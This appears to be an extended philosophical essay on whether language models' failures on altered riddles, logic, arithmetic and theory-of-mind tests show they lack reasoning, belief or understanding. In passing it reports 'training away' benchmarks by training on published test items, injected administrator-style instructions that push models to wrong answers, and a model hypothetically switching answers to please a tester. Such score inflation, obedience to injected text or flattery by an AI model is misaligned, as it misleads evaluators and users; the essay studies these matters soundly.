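| | Original riddles (% right) | Altered riddles (% right) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 |
| Average of nine models | 84.9 | 50.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3 | 47.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 |

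People and models therefore tended to make opposite errors. The models treated the altered riddles as trick questions in about half of their answers, compared with only 12 percent for people. This weakens the comparison with the Moses illusion, since most people did not give a clever answer when a question merely looked like a riddle.

There is also evidence that remembering the original riddles misled the models. The researchers gave them the first 40 percent of each original riddle and asked them to continue it word for word. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. But a model can remember a riddle and still solve the altered version. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43 percent of the riddles almost exactly, yet Gemini did better than people on the altered ones and Claude did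 worse than any other model.

The comparison doesn't directly test whether people would resist a learned answer. People got only half of the original riddles right, and the researchers excluded trials on which someone already knew the riddle, so most participants probably had no learned answer to resist. To test the parallel properly, researchers would have to teach people the original riddles and then give them the altered versions a few weeks later. The models also had to answer without extended reasoning, while people had paper and no time limit. A few of the marks are debatable too. For example, in the answer key Christmas ends on December 25, but in some traditions it lasts until January.

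### When beliefs interfere with logic

The evidence for a resemblance is better in tests of logic. Suppose all students read, and some people who read are professors. It doesn't follow that some students are professors, and most people can see this. But if we replace "are professors" with "write essays", people are much more likely to accept the argument, because its conclusion is believable. Psychologists call this a content effect, meaning that the subject matter of a problem affects how well people reason about it.

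Lampinen and colleagues wrote new problems of this kind, along with new versions of the card task, and gave them to people and to several models, including GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2. Both groups judged arguments more accurately when the believable answer was also the logical one. Even among arguments of the same type, the ones people found hard tended to be hard for the models too. On the card task, both groups did better with realistic rules, though among people this was clear only for the slowest 15 percent. The models were generally more accurate than people on this task.

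However, people and models made different mistakes on the cards. People tended to pick the two cards named in the rule, like D and 3. The models did this less often and were more likely to pick a card like F, which can't break the rule whatever is on the back. Some of these differences depended on how the researchers scored the models' answers.

Lampinen and colleagues give two possible explanations for the resemblance. Models may have picked up people's bad inferences from text that people wrote. Or models and people may have learned independently that believable conclusions are usually true, which is useful to rely on outside a logic test. The first explanation would make the shared errors much less interesting, because the models would have copied them from people.

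Newer models still show content effects when they have to answer at once. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested ten models on arguments with two premises and a conclusion. They measured the content effect as

CE = ½(Δ₁ + Δ₂),

where Δ₁ is how much more accurate a model is on valid arguments when the conclusion is plausible, and Δ₂ is how much more accurate it is on invalid arguments when the conclusion is implausible. A score of 0 means that plausibility makes no difference on average, and 1 means that it decides every answer. Qwen3-14B scored 0.213 when it answered directly but only 0.014 when it reasoned step by step. For the older Qwen2.5-32B, the score fell from 0.348 to 0.096.

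These models also erred slightly differently from people. People's main error is to accept an invalid argument because they believe its conclusion. Qwen3-14B made this error only 9 percent of the time, but it rejected 39 percent of the valid arguments that had implausible conclusions.

Bertolazzi and colleagues found a likely cause of content effects inside the models. They subtracted a model's average internal activity when it judged arguments invalid from its average activity when it judged them valid, which gave a direction representing "valid" in the space of possible activity. They did the same for true and false statements and got a similar direction. Adding the "true" direction to a model's activity could change whether it judged an argument valid, and content effects were larger in models whose two directions were more alike.

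The leading explanation for why plausibility influences people's judgements of validity is that a fast, intuitive system answers before a slower, deliberate one can check. This may be compatible with the explanation based on overlapping representations, but so far the two explanations concern different things. Researchers were still working on the problem in 2026, when the SemEval competition included a task that penalised competing systems for letting plausibility influence their judgements of validity (*FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, 2026).

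### Comparing models with an idealised human

In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2021) uses the term "anthropofabulation" for a mistake that critics can make in such comparisons. They assume that a mental capacity must take its human form, and they also exaggerate how well humans perform. The exaggeration comes from introspection and cultural tradition, which lead us to believe that we think dispassionately and know our own reasons. Psychologists have cast doubt on both beliefs.

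Buckner considers the complaint that neural networks need far more training examples than people do. He argues that an infant's ten minutes with a new toy, which a critic might count as one example, could fairly count as tens of thousands, because the infant sees the toy from many angles and its brain replays the experience during sleep. He also discusses meaningless images that networks confidently label as familiar objects. When people had to choose from a list of labels, they could often guess which one the network had picked, so its answer was less strange than it seemed.

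Buckner recommends measuring what people do instead of imagining it. People missed about one in five of the altered riddles, for example, though someone might have assumed that they always notice when a riddle has no trick. Claude Opus 4.6 missed about two in three, so a large gap can remain even when the human standard is realistic. Buckner's article deliberately excludes language and leaves open whether networks can transfer what they learn to very different tasks. His argument is therefore a warning about how to make comparisons and doesn't directly answer the robustness strategy.

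### Are human errors different?

Deflationists can reply that people make fewer errors than language models, though this depends on the task. People made fewer errors than eight of the nine models on the altered riddles, but more than any of the models on the original riddles. Most of Tversky and Kahneman's students got the Linda problem wrong.

Another reply is that human errors follow known patterns, but models' errors often do too. About 91 percent of models' wrong answers to altered riddles came from looking for a trick, whereas only 58 percent of people's wrong answers to the original riddles came from taking them too literally. A pattern also does little to excuse errors. BERT's mistakes about what follows from a sentence were predictable, and that was a reason to think it relied on shortcuts. Deflationists may mean that psychologists know the human patterns well enough to design tests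 around them, while a model may misunderstand something in a way that no person would.

People don't always correct themselves when encouraged to stop and think. Tversky and Kahneman showed 58 students an argument for each answer to the Linda problem, and 65 percent preferred the argument for the wrong answer. Training helped, but 36 percent of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses still committed the fallacy on the rating scale.

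Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) had more success in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*. Of the students who worked alone, 58 percent got the Linda problem wrong without an incentive, compared with 33 percent of those who learned that there was a correct answer and that it would earn them $4. With the same incentive, only 10 percent of students who could discuss the problem in groups of three got it wrong. But one person who sees the answer can explain it to the other two, so this doesn't show that the others would have found it by thinking harder. If a third of people fail alone, only about 4 percent of random groups of three would have no member who gets it right alone.

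Reflection reduces human errors without eliminating them, and working step by step does the same for some models, including Qwen3-14B, whose content effect almost disappeared. A deflationist who excuses people's errors because people do better after reflection should also let a model work step by step before concluding that it lacks the capacity.

The best reply is that we have independent evidence of people's capacities. Charness and colleagues cite an experiment by Fiedler in which more than 80 percent of students committed the conjunction fallacy when they judged the probability of a single event, but only 20 percent did when they judged relative frequencies. So the students' mistake on the first kind of question did not mean that they couldn't see how one group can include another. We excuse the mistake because we have seen people succeed elsewhere, not just because it is common.

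There can be evidence of this kind for models too. Qwen3-14B judged about 97 percent of the arguments correctly when it reasoned step by step, which is a good reason not to conclude from the answers it gave without doing so that it can't tell valid arguments from invalid ones. But a deflationist will ask whether it had learned these forms of argument from its training data, and we can't settle that by comparing it with people. People's errors show that a mind can have a capacity and still fail a test of it, so one failure doesn't show that a model lacks the capacity. But their errors don't show that the model has it, or that it failed for the same reason a person would.

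## How new must a test be, and what does a later success show?

Repeating the same test won't reveal whether a model's successes came from memory, but new questions might. Finding the test in the training data would be more direct evidence, but this rarely happens because companies usually keep that data secret, as Grzankowski and colleagues point out. They regard questions written specially for a test as the gold standard for ruling out data contamination.

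A question written today can't be in the training data of a model released last year, but something very similar can. Grzankowski and colleagues suggest that a false-belief story with new names might still count as contaminated, while a different scenario, with characters who believe different things, would be a bigger change. They call the question of how much novelty is enough "murky", and think anyone who uses the robustness strategy should ideally be able to answer it.

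### Three grades of change

Suppose the training data contain this problem. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday. How many does he have? The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. A tester could change it in three ways:

- **New names.** Maria picks 44 plums on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday. The answer is still 190.
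- **New setting.** A library lends 37 books on Monday, 61 on Tuesday, and twice Monday's number on Wednesday. The answer is 172.
- **New structure.** Oliver picked 190 kiwis in three days. He picked 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday. How many did he pick on Friday? The answer is (190 − 58) ÷ 3 = 44.

The change needed to reveal memorization depends on what the model has memorized. If it has memorized only the answer, 190, it will pass with Maria's plums and fail with the library books. If it has memorized a recipe, such as "add the first two numbers and twice the first", it will pass both but fail when the problem runs backwards. Only the backwards problem distinguishes a model with this recipe from one that can work out what a problem requires. But textbooks contain plenty of problems that run backwards, so a model that passes might have a recipe for those too.

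Success is most informative when the structure of a problem has changed, whereas failure is most informative when only the names have changed, because new names don't make the problem harder. Someone who understood the original problem might still get a backwards version of it wrong. A report that a model "fails on novel problems" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what was novel about them.

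Grzankowski and colleagues add that people also rely on what they have met before, as in the four-card problem. If a deflationist required a model to succeed without drawing on its training, people would fail the same standard. A more reasonable test is whether a model can go beyond the particular recipes it has seen.

### School arithmetic with new numbers

The best-known attempt to test this is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), a paper by researchers at Apple. They took 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of over 8,000 school arithmetic problems, and turned them into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They then filled in each template 50 times to make 5,000 new problems. They tested 25 models, with eight worked examples in each prompt.

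When the researchers changed only the names, models scored close to their results on the originals. Changing the numbers lowered scores more. The researchers also made a set of harder versions with extra conditions, and a second set with an added clause that sounds relevant but isn't. In one problem from that second set, five of the kiwis that Oliver picks on Sunday are "a bit smaller than average". The right answer is still 190, but Llama3-8B and o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

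| Model | Original problems (% right) | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that the models were not capable of genuine logical reasoning and were trying to reproduce steps from their training data. The first three columns support this hypothesis much more strongly for the small models than for the large ones. GPT-4o scored almost the same when the numbers changed, and o1-preview did about as well with two extra conditions as without them. So even in 2024, memory of the original problems could not explain most of the strongest models' correct answers.

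Harder arithmetic may also have caused the drop for the smaller models. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, noticed that the paper's example template could not generate the original problem, which involved 62 toys, because it allowed only totals between 100 and 500. They estimated that the larger numbers would cut Phi-3.5-mini's chance of doing all three sums correctly from 86.6 to 82.1 percent. Its actual score had fallen from 88.0 to 82.1 percent. For Llama3-8B, though, the estimated difference was less than one percentage point, and both estimates rest on a single template.

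Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, checked the whole set and confirmed that the numbers were larger. They reran the test on 20 of the open-weight models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. In four of those, the change was no longer significant once they allowed for the size of the numbers. The remaining failures had different causes. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it could write a program to do the arithmetic, and Gemma-2b did better when the worked examples began by listing the known quantities. Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B were the only models whose failures they could attribute only to patterns learned in training.

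This doesn't show that the other 12 models were unaffected. With only 100 original problems for comparison, a real drop of a few points can easily fail to reach statistical significance. But the general claim about language models seems premature, since the same fall in score can come from weak arithmetic in one model and from memorised patterns in another.

In a revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under the assumptions that Ivanova and her colleagues prefer. They reject those assumptions, which treat each answer as a weighted coin toss. They argue that someone who truly understands a problem should get it right again whenever only the names change. But Gemma2-9b solved some of the original problems and then failed on versions with different names and the same numbers. This is better evidence for their view than the average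 scores are, because neither harder arithmetic nor a new structure can explain it. The evidence would be stronger if they had given the same problems to schoolchildren, since they assume that children would answer consistently.

### Are small kiwis irrelevant?

The irrelevant clause caused by far the largest drop, and it lowered the scores of GPT-4o and o1-preview too. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the models were making a reasonable guess, because people would not normally mention the small kiwis unless they were supposed to make a difference.

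Apple had not released its problems with irrelevant clauses, so the post's experiment used 945 new ones written by Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did about as badly on these as the 2024 models had on Apple's. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of the clauses to be irrelevant. On those 117, the three models scored at most two points below their usual level, a difference that could be due to chance.

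The filter weakens this argument. A clause that leads language models to make a mistake is also likely to be one that a language model labels ambiguous, so GPT-5.5 may have removed the problems that would have revealed the failure. A second model judging the same clauses would have kept 36 percent of them, compared with GPT-5.5's 12 percent, although the drop was also negligible on the second model's selection. People should have sorted the clauses, or at least tried the problems.

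Some of the original mistakes are also hard to explain as reasonable guesses. One problem gives the current prices of some school supplies and asks what Liam should pay now, given that prices were 10 percent lower last year. o1-preview took 10 percent off the current prices. Mirzadeh and colleagues also showed models eight worked examples in which the right answer ignored a similar clause. Llama-3-8B did no better, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. If the mistakes came only from uncertainty about what the questioner wanted, the examples should have reduced them. But both are small models from 2024, and the post gives some reason to think that newer models ignore a clause when it plainly doesn't matter.

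### The same problems in 2026

In August 2026, *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* reported 4,473 tests made from the same 100 problems, using seven kinds of change at five levels each. A model counted as collapsing if it scored below 80 percent of its score on the unaltered problems. None of the four models collapsed when the problems were paraphrased or laid out differently. The two stronger ones, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, also withstood misspellings, padding and irrelevant sentences. GPT-4o-mini collapsed at the mildest level of irrelevant sentences.

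This is good evidence that the stronger models no longer depend on exact wording, but they may still be relying on memorised answers. The problems have been public for years, and every reworded problem kept its original numbers and answer. A model that had memorised the answers could therefore pass all the rewordings, just as it could pass the version with Maria's plums.

All four models collapsed under conflicting instructions and did badly on problems with an impossible premise, but neither failure is likely to reflect an inability to solve arithmetic problems. In the conflicting-instruction tests, the tester leaves the problem unchanged but adds a suggestion or an order that conflicts with solving it correctly. The two stronger models collapsed only at the highest level, where the added text might claim to come from an administrator overriding the question. A student who wrote down a wrong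 answer because the head teacher told them to would have shown something about obedience, not arithmetic. GPT-4o-mini's failure is stronger evidence of a lack of understanding, because it collapsed at the second level, where the added text only hints at the wrong operation. Someone who understood the problem should be able to ignore a bad hint.

Problems with impossible premises come closer to testing the capacity. If a problem said that Oliver ate 200 of his 190 kiwis, a person picturing the kiwis would object, while someone only manipulating numbers might not. Three of the models flagged the impossibility only 7 or 8 percent of the time. Their instructions to return a number don't explain this by themselves, because the models had the same instructions when a problem left out essential information, and they flagged that more than 90 percent of the time. The difference may be that an impossible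 problem still has a sum the model can do, whereas a problem with missing information offers no number to return.

Yet Phi4-mini, the worst model at solving ordinary problems, flagged impossible premises most often, at 47 percent. If both tests measured one capacity, we would expect better solvers to notice more of these premises. The results fit better with two abilities, one for solving a problem and one for checking that it makes sense. A deflationist can fairly say that the stronger models lack much of the ability to check, but this doesn't show that they lack the ability to solve.

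### When a newer model passes

The new items discussed so far were written after the model was trained, but once testers publish them, the next model may have trained on them. Ullman foresaw this in 2023 and declined to provide a program for generating more altered stories, because a future model could "gobble up" the output and pass without having learned to reason about beliefs. In a footnote, he apologised to future researchers because just publishing his examples had probably made their work harder.

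He and his co-authors later named the problem "training away". Hu and colleagues illustrate it with a machine that answers multiplication problems by looking them up in a table. Whenever it gets one wrong, someone adds the correct answer to the table. Its score on previously published problems rises steadily, though it still can't multiply. They worry most about models that people can reach only through a company's servers, since the company can keep updating them and may train them on the questions testers send in.

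Hu and colleagues' claim that writing new items can't solve this problem seems too strong. The machine with the table would fail on any sum not yet in its table. But each new item would expose it only once, so a tester would need a constant supply. They recommend testing open models whose weights stay fixed. Fixed weights prevent a model from changing between tests, but they don't help if the model trained on the published items before its release. It is safest to test a model with fixed weights on items written after those weights were released.

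They don't show that any company has trained away a theory-of-mind test, and it would be hard for an outsider to find out. *GSM-Symbolic* does include a small experiment on training on test variants, in which Mirzadeh and colleagues trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 arithmetic problems with one extra condition. The model got slightly better at other problems of that kind and worse at problems with two extra conditions. The experiment used only one small model, but it suggests that one way to check whether a test has been trained away is to see whether the improvement extends to problems changed one step further.

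In the January 2026 retest, reasoning models passed most of Ullman's variations, which, in terms of the kiwi problem, had a new setting but an old structure. The stories were new, so the models could not have remembered the answers. But the principles behind them, such as the trusted friend and the misleading label, had been public since 2023, so the models may have learned a recipe for each variation.

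### Why trust the same test for children?

Ullman rejects Kosinski's view that we must either doubt theory-of-mind tests or accept that a model that passes them has theory of mind. People judge what is going on in someone else's head partly from what they know about how that person works. We can ignore a recorded message that tells us to have a nice day, but it would be rude to ignore a person who said the same words and meant them. Likewise, children receive far less input than a language model and probably have differently structured minds, so we can trust a test for children and still doubt that a machine that passes it has theory of mind.

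Hu and colleagues make a similar point with the mirror test. Suppose an engineer programs a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but that would not show that it recognises itself or that the test is useless for children. We know why the robot moved its arm, and we have no reason to think that children work that way.

Ullman is right that a test can be good for one group and bad for another. A four-year-old who passes the Sally-Anne task has not read thousands of discussions of it, so memory is hardly a serious rival explanation for the child's success, as it is for a language model's. But this reason for treating children and models differently gets weaker as the test items get newer. If a model passed stories with an unfamiliar structure, written after its release, its training data would explain much less of its success. Someone who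 still doubted that the model had the capacity would have to rely on the other difference, that models are built differently from children. That may be a good reason for doubt, but it is no longer the robustness strategy, which is based on failures.

### A machine that looks up every answer

Ullman cites Block's argument, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), that no amount of good behaviour can settle whether a system is intelligent. Block argues that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the kind of information processing that produces it, so two systems could behave alike in every possible situation and still differ in intelligence.

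His example is a machine that holds a conversation by looking up its replies. There are only finitely many sentences below a given length, so only finitely many sensible conversations would fit into, say, an hour. In the example, programmers have stored all of them. Each time someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the conversation so far and prints the next line. It would reply as sensibly as a person, but all the intelligence in its replies would belong to the programmers.

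The robustness strategy could never reveal that this machine lacks intelligence, because the machine has a stored reply for every rewording or restructuring of a question. If Block is right, then passing every possible test within the hour would not prove that a system is intelligent. Some philosophers disagree with his diagnosis. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the nature of the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than of its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence.

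The machine is limited as a model of real systems because its table would be too large. Suppose a conversation has 30 remarks, with 1,000 sensible choices for each. The table would need 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, entries, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even school arithmetic would require a very large table. The template about toys that Ivanova and colleagues examined can produce roughly 100 million problems just by changing the numbers. A language model that solves nearly all of them can't be looking up each answer, so it must be computing something.

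That isn't enough to show that it understands the problem, because a very short recipe, "subtract the other toys from the total", works for all 100 million. Block's argument shows that perfect behaviour is logically compatible with a lookup table. Real models are too small to hold such a table, so the practical question is how general their recipes are. Problems with new structures can help to answer that, though they wouldn't help to detect Block's machine.

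### Does the standard keep moving?

Newer models pass most of Ullman's alterations, but sceptics can reply that the alterations have leaked into the training data, or that passing wouldn't prove anything anyway. An inflationist may object that sceptics are no longer testing a claim if they count every failure against the model and no success for it. Hu and colleagues complain that the field has come to resemble a game of "Whac-a-Model", in which new models keep appearing and researchers keep hitting them with new and seemingly unrelated tests.

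The sceptic can reply that the tests were only ever evidence about a process. The question about Sam's popcorn was meant to test whether the model worked out what Sam believed, and a pass is weaker evidence of that if the model had seen the story beforehand. Similarly, a teacher who replaces a leaked exam paper is still applying the same standard, that students should know the subject.

This is a good reply when the test has leaked or is likely to have leaked, but it doesn't justify ignoring every success. If failing a test would have counted against a model, passing it must count in the model's favour, at least a little, unless something about the test has changed. A model's success is not enough reason to conclude that the test leaked.

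Inflationists can move the standard too. Deciding that the small kiwis were ambiguous, after models had tripped over them, is an example, even if the decision turns out to be correct. The best protection for either side is to commit themselves before seeing the results. A deflationist who wanted to keep the claim testable could specify:

- the capacity, the tasks that call for it, and whatever else those tasks demand. Hu and colleagues recommend adding controls for the extra demands, and measuring how people do instead of assuming that they get everything right.
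- the grade of change, together with a model whose weights are fixed and items written after its release. The items should stay private until the test.
- the number of items, the statistical assumptions, and how large a drop would count as a failure.
- the mistakes that the rival explanation predicts. A model that turns every number into an operation should answer 185 to the kiwi problem, and an answer of 180 would need a different explanation.
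- the result that would lead them to withdraw the claim.

Sceptics most often leave out the last item. For instance, someone who thinks that models solve arithmetic problems by following memorised recipes could predict that running the problems backwards will lower a model's score by at least 20 points more than it lowers people's scores. If the model's score fell by no more than people's, they would have to give up that explanation of its successes, or at least find another test on which that explanation and its alternatives imply different results. They could still deny that the model understands numbers, but they would have to say what understanding requires beyond solving the problems.

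## Which capacity is at issue, and what follows for having a mind?

A deflationist who names the capacity before testing for it must also say what would count as having it. Two people can agree about every answer a model gives and still disagree about whether it believes anything, because they mean different things by "believe". Millière and Buckner trace many of the arguments about language models to disagreements about what language and cognition are.

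### How much does belief involve?

Grzankowski and colleagues illustrate the specificity problem with the discomfort people tend to feel when they see evidence against their beliefs. This discomfort might be part of what it is to believe something, or it might just be common among human believers, like having a heartbeat, in which case a machine could have beliefs without it.

Their example of a fine-grained account comes from the philosophers Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, who include the discomfort in their theory of belief. On this account, we learn what belief is from the psychological laws that govern it, and some of these laws concern how people escape discomfort. In a 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had people do a dull task and then asked them to tell someone that it was fun. People who received $1 for this lie later rated the task as more enjoyable than people who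 received $20 did. The usual explanation is that $20 was a good enough reason to lie but $1 wasn't, so the people who got $1 felt bad about lying and escaped the feeling by coming to believe that the task had been fun. A system that stores information and acts on it, but feels nothing when contradicted, might therefore have no beliefs.

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, gives a much coarser account. We can predict what something will do by treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expecting it to act accordingly. If this method reliably predicts a great deal of a thing's behaviour, Dennett counts it as a believer in the fullest sense. A chess program won't take your knight, he writes, because it knows it would lose its rook and doesn't want to.

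The same test result can count against belief on one account and in favour of it on the other. Suppose a model has said that a certain bridge opened in 1932, and a tester shows it a reliable record that gives 1937. The model accepts the correction without resistance and uses 1937 from then on. On the fine-grained account, the lack of resistance is some evidence that the model had no belief to give up. On Dennett's account, the change counts in favour of belief, because a rational agent that wants to be accurate ought to change its mind when shown a reliable record. If the model then switched to 1950 just because the tester typed "I think it was 1950", Dennett's method would start to fail too, unless we could predict the switch by supposing that the model wanted to please.

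Some models seem to behave as though contradictions bothered them. *Kernels of Selfhood* (2025) reports that GPT-4o showed humanlike patterns of cognitive consistency, and that these depended on free choice. But a system could adjust its answers this way without feeling anything, so a defender of the fine-grained account can still say the essential part is missing.

Requiring discomfort seems too strict even for people. Someone who believes that a shop closes at five and learns that it closes at six will usually feel little discomfort, but they still held the first belief. Dennett's account may be too generous, since his method also works on thermostats. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests a standard in between. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells, and no single chemical or mechanical explanation covers just those cases. They are alike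 in that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. A thermostat would presumably not qualify, because one simple mechanism explains everything it does.

Dennett places few limits on what a believer can be made of, but he does require robustness. If rewording a question makes a model contradict itself, we can no longer predict much of its behaviour by attributing beliefs to it. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tested whether models' answers were coherent enough for this kind of prediction. It found that describing early models as having beliefs was not necessarily useful, but that highly capable models were coherent enough for such descriptions to predict their behaviour well. This is good evidence that the highly capable models have beliefs in Dennett's sense. The paper acknowledges that a sceptic could accept all of these results and still deny that the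 models believe anything.

### The same answers or the same computation?

The term "theory of mind" is similarly ambiguous. Hu and colleagues point out that researchers use it both for people's ability to work out what others think and for the way they do it. Suppose a person infers a mental state M from an action by a computation f, and a model that reads about the same action reaches an answer M′ by a computation f′. We can ask whether the model gives the same answers as people (M′ = M) or whether it reaches them in the same way (f′ = f).

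Hu and colleagues think this distinction explains why studies seem to disagree. Kosinski compared models' answers with children's, whereas Ullman altered the stories to find out how GPT-3.5 reached its answers. A model can match children on the standard stories without working them out as children do, so both kinds of result can be correct.

This can't be the whole explanation, though. When people pass an altered story and a model fails it, their answers differ, so the model also doesn't match people's behaviour on that story. Part of the disagreement is about how wide a range of stories a model has to get right.

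How much a failure shows also depends on how the capacity is defined. If a model used the same computation as people, and nothing interfered, it would give the same answers. A clear and repeatable difference is therefore strong evidence that the model's computation, f′, is not the human one, f. But the model might still have another way of working out what people think, one that fails in different cases.

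Hu and colleagues would rather test the computation behind theory of mind, because too many kinds of behaviour can show it to list them all. They compare making such a list to writing out every multiplication problem instead of studying how to multiply. With AGENT, one test they recommend, researchers can train a system on agents that save effort by crossing a bridge instead of walking around a pit. A system that learned only about bridges would then fail when tested on agents that go through a hole in a barrier.

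This is a better test than another Sally-Anne story, but it is still a test of behaviour. Psychologists also disagree about which computation people use. People may have something like a theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions, and explain what someone did by inferring the beliefs and desires behind it. They may instead imagine themselves in the other person's place, or go straight from visible cues to a judgement. Until psychologists know which method people use, nobody can be sure that a model uses the same one.

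### Does the method have to be human?

Matching the human computation may also be the wrong standard. Most people know 3 × 7 by heart, so a machine that looks up the answer in a table does roughly what they do. A pocket calculator works in binary, which hardly anyone does in their head, but it can multiply numbers that aren't in the table. If we want to know which machine can multiply, the calculator's unfamiliar method shouldn't count against it.

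Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a model's method can't be general if it differs substantially from the human one, even when the model performs as well as people or better. They think competence depends on how general and flexible a method is. On this view, a network that had learned a general way of adding would be competent at addition even if no person had ever added that way, whereas a table of memorised sums would not be.

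They consider the objection that people are the right standard because human beings are the only undisputed example of thinking with language, and models learn from text people wrote. They accept that research has to begin by comparing models with people, but think human capacities should guide the search without setting the requirements. If we defined a capacity partly by its physical basis in the brain, no silicon computer could have it, whatever the experiments showed.

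That is a good argument against requiring neurons, but not against requiring the human algorithm, since a computer could in principle run the same algorithm as a brain. Millière and Rathkopf's case against requiring the human algorithm relies on their claim that generality is what matters. Whether they are right depends on what we want to find out.

Similarity to people matters a great deal in the case of Centaur, a language model that its developers trained on more than ten million decisions from 160 psychology experiments and presented as a possible step towards a unified theory of human cognition. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) object that training a model to reproduce people's choices will make it good at reproducing them, whatever mechanism it uses. On one standard decision task, other language models that had received only information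 about the task's structure came close to Centaur, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. Da Pelo and colleagues call inferring a humanlike mechanism from humanlike results the "ascription fallacy", and compare such models to aeroplanes, which fly by a different mechanism from birds.

If Centaur is supposed to explain human decisions, its method has to resemble ours. But a model could work out what Sally believes in a false-belief task by a different method, just as an aeroplane can fly without explaining how birds do. Da Pelo and colleagues go further and deny that current models are cognitive, in a sense that requires structural similarity to people. Millière and Rathkopf would probably call that requirement chauvinistic.

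The robustness strategy doesn't have to be chauvinist. Failures on altered tests are evidence that a method isn't general, whether or not people use that method. The strategy becomes chauvinist if the tester treats a mistake as disqualifying just because no person would make it. People's methods have their own weaknesses, and we should expect a general but unfamiliar method to have some unfamiliar ones.

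### Two accounts of understanding

*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two accounts of understanding. The model-based account holds that understanding consists of what a system has inside it, such as the right representations or algorithms, while the ability-based account holds that it consists of what the system can do.

They imagine two systems that predict how far an object will fall in a given time. LOOK-UP has a table of measured distances. EQUATION uses the formula

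d = ½gt²,

where d is the distance, g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. The formula ignores air resistance, so EQUATION gets only 76 percent of the questions on a test right, compared with 83 percent for LOOK-UP. Someone who thinks that understanding just is a good test score will say that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. Someone who cares about what is inside will probably choose EQUATION, because it represents how distance depends on time.

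But an ability-based account can favour EQUATION too, if the ability has to extend beyond the test. Suppose LOOK-UP has entries for two seconds and three seconds but nothing in between. LOOK-UP then gives no answer for 2.5 seconds, while EQUATION gives about 30.6 metres.

The two accounts can therefore agree about which system understands more, but they differ over what a failure means. On an ability-based account, failing on new cases is itself a lack of understanding. The models in the Potemkin study, which defined concepts correctly and then misapplied them, would not fully understand those concepts. On a model-based account, their mistakes are only evidence about what is inside them, and researchers who looked inside might find it misleading. Wessel's discovery of a circuit for abstract rules in models that mostly failed to apply them would matter more on this account.

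Looking more closely can also count against a model. Chen and colleagues mention a system that predicted taxi routes well, even though the map implied by its predictions contained impossible streets. On a model-based account, that is a reason to doubt that the system understood the city.

Each account has a problem on its own. If someone usually misapplied Newton's law of gravitation, we would hesitate to say that they understood it, even if researchers found the law encoded in their brain. And the specificity problem arises again, because a finite number of test results doesn't determine how broad an ability we should infer. If EQUATION is right about objects falling in a vacuum, we might say that it understands falling objects in general, or only falling objects in a vacuum.

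Chen and colleagues also recommend saying exactly which system a claim is about, such as GPT-4 with or without a tool for running code. GPT-3.5's failures can't show that language models as a class lack theory of mind.

### Having part of a capacity

As Grzankowski and colleagues state it, the robustness strategy treats a capacity as something a model either has or lacks. But Chen and colleagues argue that understanding comes in degrees. On a model-based account, a system that represents Newton's laws of motion understands the planets more deeply than one that represents only Kepler's laws, because Kepler's laws follow from Newton's. On an ability-based account, deeper understanding means succeeding more often or on a wider range of tasks.

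Theory of mind may also come in parts. GPT-4 often failed to infer a character's belief from what she could see, but it could usually work out what she liked once the story had made her belief clear. We could separate three capacities, each including the one before:

- **C₁:** working out that someone who was away when an object moved will still expect to find it in the old place.
- **C₂:** also taking account of what people can see, read and hear.
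- **C₃:** also working out what one person thinks another person believes.

If a model fails only when a container is transparent, we have a reason to doubt that it has C₂ or C₃. Whether we should also doubt that it has C₁ depends on its mistakes. If the model always names the old place, that simple shortcut would explain both its failures and its successes, and we would have less reason to think that it has even C₁. But if it correctly names the new place when the person stayed in the room and watched the object move, the shortcut can't explain all its successes, and C₁ is a better explanation.

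Inflationists could abuse this approach by narrowing the capacity after every failure. If a model fails with transparent containers, they could credit it with "theory of mind for opaque containers". If it then fails with opaque jars, they could credit it with "theory of mind for opaque boxes". Eventually the capacity would just be a list of the tests the model had passed. A narrower capacity explains something only if it predicts success on tests nobody has tried yet.

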